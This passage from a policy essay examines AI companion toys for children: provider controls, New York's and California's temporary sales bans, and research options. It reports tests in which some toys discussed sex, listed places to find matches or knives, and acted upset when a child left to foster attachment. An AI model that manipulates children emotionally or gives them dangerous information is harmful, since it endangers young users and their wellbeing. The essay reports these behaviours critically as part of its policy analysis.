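The Cambridge researchers are more open to the toys than Fairplay is. Some early-years practitioners in their study thought AI toys could eventually help children with language and communication. The researchers want makers to consult safeguarding specialists, test toys with children before release, and limit how much a toy encourages a child to befriend or confide in it. 5Rights Foundation suggests testing with simulated children as a safer alternative to exposing real ones to harm. A maker can do both, using simulations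 first to find the worst replies and then testing with real children to find strange ones.

### What companies promise

Model providers' age limits, and even Google's ban on products for minors, seem to do little to keep their models out of toys. According to Fairplay, Curio and the maker of the Loona robot dog already use OpenAI's technology, and Mattel has partnered with OpenAI.

The Cambridge researchers want tighter controls on outside companies' access to AI models. A model provider could require a toy maker to submit its test results and its plan for checking on children after the sale. The provider could enforce this by cutting off access, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. Such a requirement would do more than another age limit to prevent dependence and to ensure that companions are evaluated over time.

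Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, observe that leading providers, notably OpenAI, appear to have tightened their approach while regulators were responding to a series of tragedies. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek support offline and avoid immersive romantic role-play. These principles partly meet the design duty, but OpenAI wrote them for teenagers. A company making an AI toy bear for five-year-olds must write its own rules on pretend play and bedtime.

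OpenAI also said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Because these tests take place before release, they can't show whether teenagers become dependent over months of use.

Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, with a daily limit that started at two hours and shrank until then. This meets the design duty for every teenager whose age the company identifies correctly, and the shrinking limit resembles the gradual reduction that the eSafety Commissioner recommends. Four weeks may still be short for somebody who talks to a character every night. The company still has a duty to check on these teenagers after their access ends, because some may have slept better and others may have moved to a different chatbot. It could find out by contacting a sample of them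 a few months later.

The main long-standing industry standards for toys, ASTM F963 in the United States and EN 71 in Europe, deal with other dangers, such as small parts, flammable fabric and toxic chemicals.

The Cambridge researchers would like AI toys to carry a safety kitemark, a label showing that a product has met a standard. Parents would probably welcome one, but Bondu had two certifications when it left children's conversations exposed. A useful label would name the software version tested and expire when the maker changed the model. It could also show how long researchers had followed children who use the toy at home, which they have not yet done for most AI toys on sale today.

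## Whether to ban AI toys until more is known

Two American states will soon temporarily ban sales of AI companion toys. California's ban starts on 1 January 2027 and New York's about seven weeks later. Neither state has assigned anyone to find out how the toys affect children before the bans expire.

### What New York and California have banned

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 24 November 2026. It takes effect 90 days after signing, too late for the 2026 holiday season, according to Hughes (2026), *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*. California's governor had already signed SB 867 on 10 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), which reproduces the final text.

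| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Toys covered | For children aged 12 and under | For children under 16 |
| Starts | 22 February 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ends | February 2032 | 1 January 2031 |
| What it bans | Making, distributing, exchanging and selling | Making, exchanging and selling |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation | Injured people can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater |
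| Research during the ban | None required | None required |

The source for California's start date is a blog, toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), but the date matches when the state's new laws usually take effect. Families in both states can keep the toys they already own.

New York's attorney general doesn't have to prove that a toy injured anyone. But the law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets her sue only an "operator", meaning a business that operates or provides the companion inside the toy. A court may have to decide whether a shop that stocks the toy "provides" the companion. In California, retailers wanted to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), but the bill's final text contains no such condition.

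Both laws rely on the definitions in the states' existing companion laws, which cover systems that keep up a relationship over time, so they don't ban every toy that talks. A talking bear that keeps no memory of the previous day's conversations and never asks how a child feels could probably stay on sale in both states, even if it gave the child dangerous information, such as where to find matches.

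That result is odd because much of the evidence Hochul's office cited was about matches and sex. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) quotes the office's summary of tests by a consumer watchdog, in which some toys talked about sex in depth, told testers where to find matches, and acted upset when a child had to leave. Of these behaviors, only acting upset has much to do with dependence.

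New York's bill originally included a study of the toys. The version that the New York State Senate printed in March 2026 gave four state offices four years to report on the toys' risks and benefits, including whether they create dependency or replace human contact, what they teach, and how many parents use the controls. Legislators removed that section before passing the bill. In June, the sponsor's press release, *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (New York State Senate, 2026), still described the four offices' study, although the version of the bill it cited no longer contained one. When Hochul signed the law, the sponsor again said that the pause would give the state time to study the toys.

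### The case for waiting

Supporters of a ban argue that harm might take years to appear. If a toy swears, the problem is obvious immediately, but a child who gets less practice at making up after quarrels may not show the effects until much later. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on AI toys, says in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) that we won't know all the long-term effects until the first generation raised with such toys grows up.

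Young children also can't weigh that risk for themselves. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told NPR that it was "ridiculous" to expect them to avoid the potential harm (Michigan Public, 2025). Parents can decide for them, but have no long-term results to consult.

Supporters of a temporary ban argue that companies should have to show their toys are safe before selling them. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California told legislators that children shouldn't be the "testing ground" for unregulated AI companionship products. Supporters also argue that most children would lose very little by waiting, because they can play with something else. The academy pointed out that SB 867 leaves ordinary interactive toys and educational technology on sale.

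The argument for a temporary ban depends on the possible harm being larger than the benefit a child gives up, and doesn't require proof that the toys are harmful. That seems true for a four-year-old who has ordinary toys. It is less certain for an autistic child who finds it easier to practise conversation with a machine, though the evidence for that benefit is mostly anecdotal.

Cross's point is also a problem for a ban of four or five years. If the harm shows only after a whole childhood of use, the ban will expire too early, and while it lasts no new children will be growing up with toys bought in those states. Supporters need to say what shorter-term evidence would be enough. They could reasonably start with lost sleep, abandoned friendships and distress that lasts after a toy is gone, which would all show up within a year.

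### Can research continue under a ban?

Hinduja argued against SB 867 in August, before it passed. His main argument is that a ban would prevent researchers from studying how children use the toys at home. Researchers can observe a child's first encounter with a toy in an afternoon, but they can learn the effects of a year of ordinary use only while families have the toys.

However, a trial doesn't require the toy to be on sale. The families who hosted ELLA didn't buy it. Researchers could lend toys to families who agree to take part, or follow children who already own one.

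The wording of the two laws makes research harder than it needs to be. New York's law bans distributing the toys as well as selling them, and has no exemption for research. Read literally, it could stop a university from lending 300 talking bears to families in Brooklyn. California's law doesn't mention lending or giving, so researchers there could probably lend out toys made elsewhere, but they couldn't build their own. Hinduja's objection is therefore a good one against both laws, particularly New York's, but a sentence exempting approved studies would answer most of it.

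Leaving AI toys on sale does not produce research by itself. Companies already sell millions of them a year, but nobody has yet published a study that follows children with a language-model toy for a year. The children who use these toys bear whatever risk there is, and if one becomes dependent, there is usually no researcher to notice.

Children in a trial also face a risk, but an ethics committee has reviewed it, the family can leave at any time, and researchers are watching for harm. A trial also exposes far fewer children. If 2% of children became dependent on an AI toy bear, that would be about six children in a trial of 300, compared with about 2,000 if a company sold 100,000 bears before investigating.

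A ban could reduce the research that companies pay for. Under both laws, a maker with excellent results from a trial in another state still couldn't sell its toy until the ban expired. Makers would have more reason to pay for trials if good results could end the ban early for the toys tested.

### A repaired bear and a bunny that failed twice

Hinduja also argues that public scrutiny works without a ban. PIRG exposed Kumma's replies, and the company repaired the bear within weeks.

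PIRG's tests of seven toys in November 2026 give this argument some support. Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, so its repair seems to have lasted a year. But Alilo's plastic bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although its maker had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first tests. A $120 panda from GoLabs gave the testers a ten-point list of places to look for knives.

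Public testing can get a fault fixed if the company is willing and able to fix it, but it covers only some of the toys. Child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site alone, and a new toy can have the same faults as an older one.

The repairs provide almost no evidence about whether children will become dependent on the toys. A bear that has stopped discussing matches may still keep a child up past bedtime, and she may like it more without the alarming answers. Common Sense Media found features that encourage attachment in all three toys it tested, a separate problem from their harmful answers. A tester could catch a toy sounding hurt when a child says goodbye, and the maker could remove the line, but if a child loses friendships, there is no embarrassing transcript to pressure the maker into a repair.

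More than 155 groups and experts have asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent testing shows that they are safe. The value of that condition depends on what the tests cover, since Kumma might already pass a test that consisted only of questions about knives and sex.

### Careful companies and phones

Hinduja describes two toys. One gives parents transcripts, deletes them after 90 days and has working controls. The other has none of these features. He thinks SB 867 removes any reason to invest in safety because it would ban both.

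He is right that makers get no credit under the ban for those features. But the ban does encourage them to remove the features that make a toy a companion, since doing so may allow them to keep selling it. A bear that doesn't remember conversations or claim to be a friend is also less likely to make a child dependent on it. However, a maker could make these changes, leave the toy's safety filters as poor as before, and still avoid the ban.

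His remaining objection is that children will use chatbots on phones and tablets instead. In a national study, he and Justin Patchin found that three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced SB 867, cited the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. But Setzer was using the Character.AI app, which a ban on toys doesn't affect.

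Both states have dealt with phones separately. California limited minors' time with chatbots in SB 1119, and New York passed its own law in October. Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that companies must block harmful features, including pretending to be a friend, for users under 18. Hughes notes that the law's twelve categories of unsafe feature include features that foster emotional dependence.

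New York regulates the features of companion apps but bans AI toys altogether. That difference is easier to defend for a four-year-old, who can't download an app if her parents decide not to buy her an AI toy, than for a twelve-year-old with her own phone. California's ban is harder to justify for the oldest children it covers, since a 15-year-old could talk to a companion on a phone but couldn't buy the same companion in a plush toy.

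### Four options between a ban and open sale

Legislators could let some families have AI toys while researchers learn more. The main options differ in how many children they expose to the toys and whether they produce any evidence.

| Option | Who could have the toy | What it would teach us | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | A few hundred families in a study | Whether dependence is common | Volunteers may differ from ordinary buyers |
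| Sale with required follow-up | Anyone | How often rarer harms occur | Many children use the toy before the first results |
| Age limit | Families with older children | Nothing, unless someone also runs a study | Sellers can change the age on the label |
| Approval that expires | Anyone, for a fixed period | Something new at each renewal | Regulators may renew out of habit |

An age limit is the simplest of these, and Common Sense Media (2026) advises parents not to give AI toys to children aged five and under. But many of the Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as three while showing an age setting of 16 to 18. A legal limit would have to cover both how a company markets a toy, as California's definition does, and the age it prints on the box.

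The other options work better in sequence. A maker could start by studying 300 families. If none of their children showed a particular harm that researchers could reliably detect, the true rate of that harm would probably be below 1%. The regulator could then allow sales to 3,000 families, with required follow-up, which could lower that limit to 0.1%. After that, the maker could sell to anyone for two years, but would then lose its approval unless it had produced new evidence. If the maker changed the toy's language model, it would have to start again with a small group of families.

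New York's abandoned study would make a good renewal test. The regulator could set limits in advance, then check whether children had become dependent, whether the toy had replaced time with people, and whether parents used the controls. It needn't require proof of educational value for toys sold as fun.

A company the size of Mattel could afford this more easily than a start-up could. The regulator could reduce the cost by running one trial for several makers, with a shared comparison group of children who get plain toys. It would also need enough staff to refuse a renewal. Even lighter rules can be hard to pass. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a Maryland bill to regulate AI toys did not pass. By contrast, California's Assembly passed its ban by 74 votes to 1, according to the California State Senate.

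Toys that present themselves as friends to children under about seven are better kept off general sale until a limited release has gone well, because those children lose little by waiting and can't easily switch to a phone. For older children, allowing sales with required follow-up makes more sense, provided the toy also follows the rules for apps.

New York could move towards this by restoring the study, exempting approved research and letting a toy return early if it passes. Unless legislators act, the ban will end in February 2032 whether or not anyone has studied the toys, and a child who was four when it started will be nine by then.
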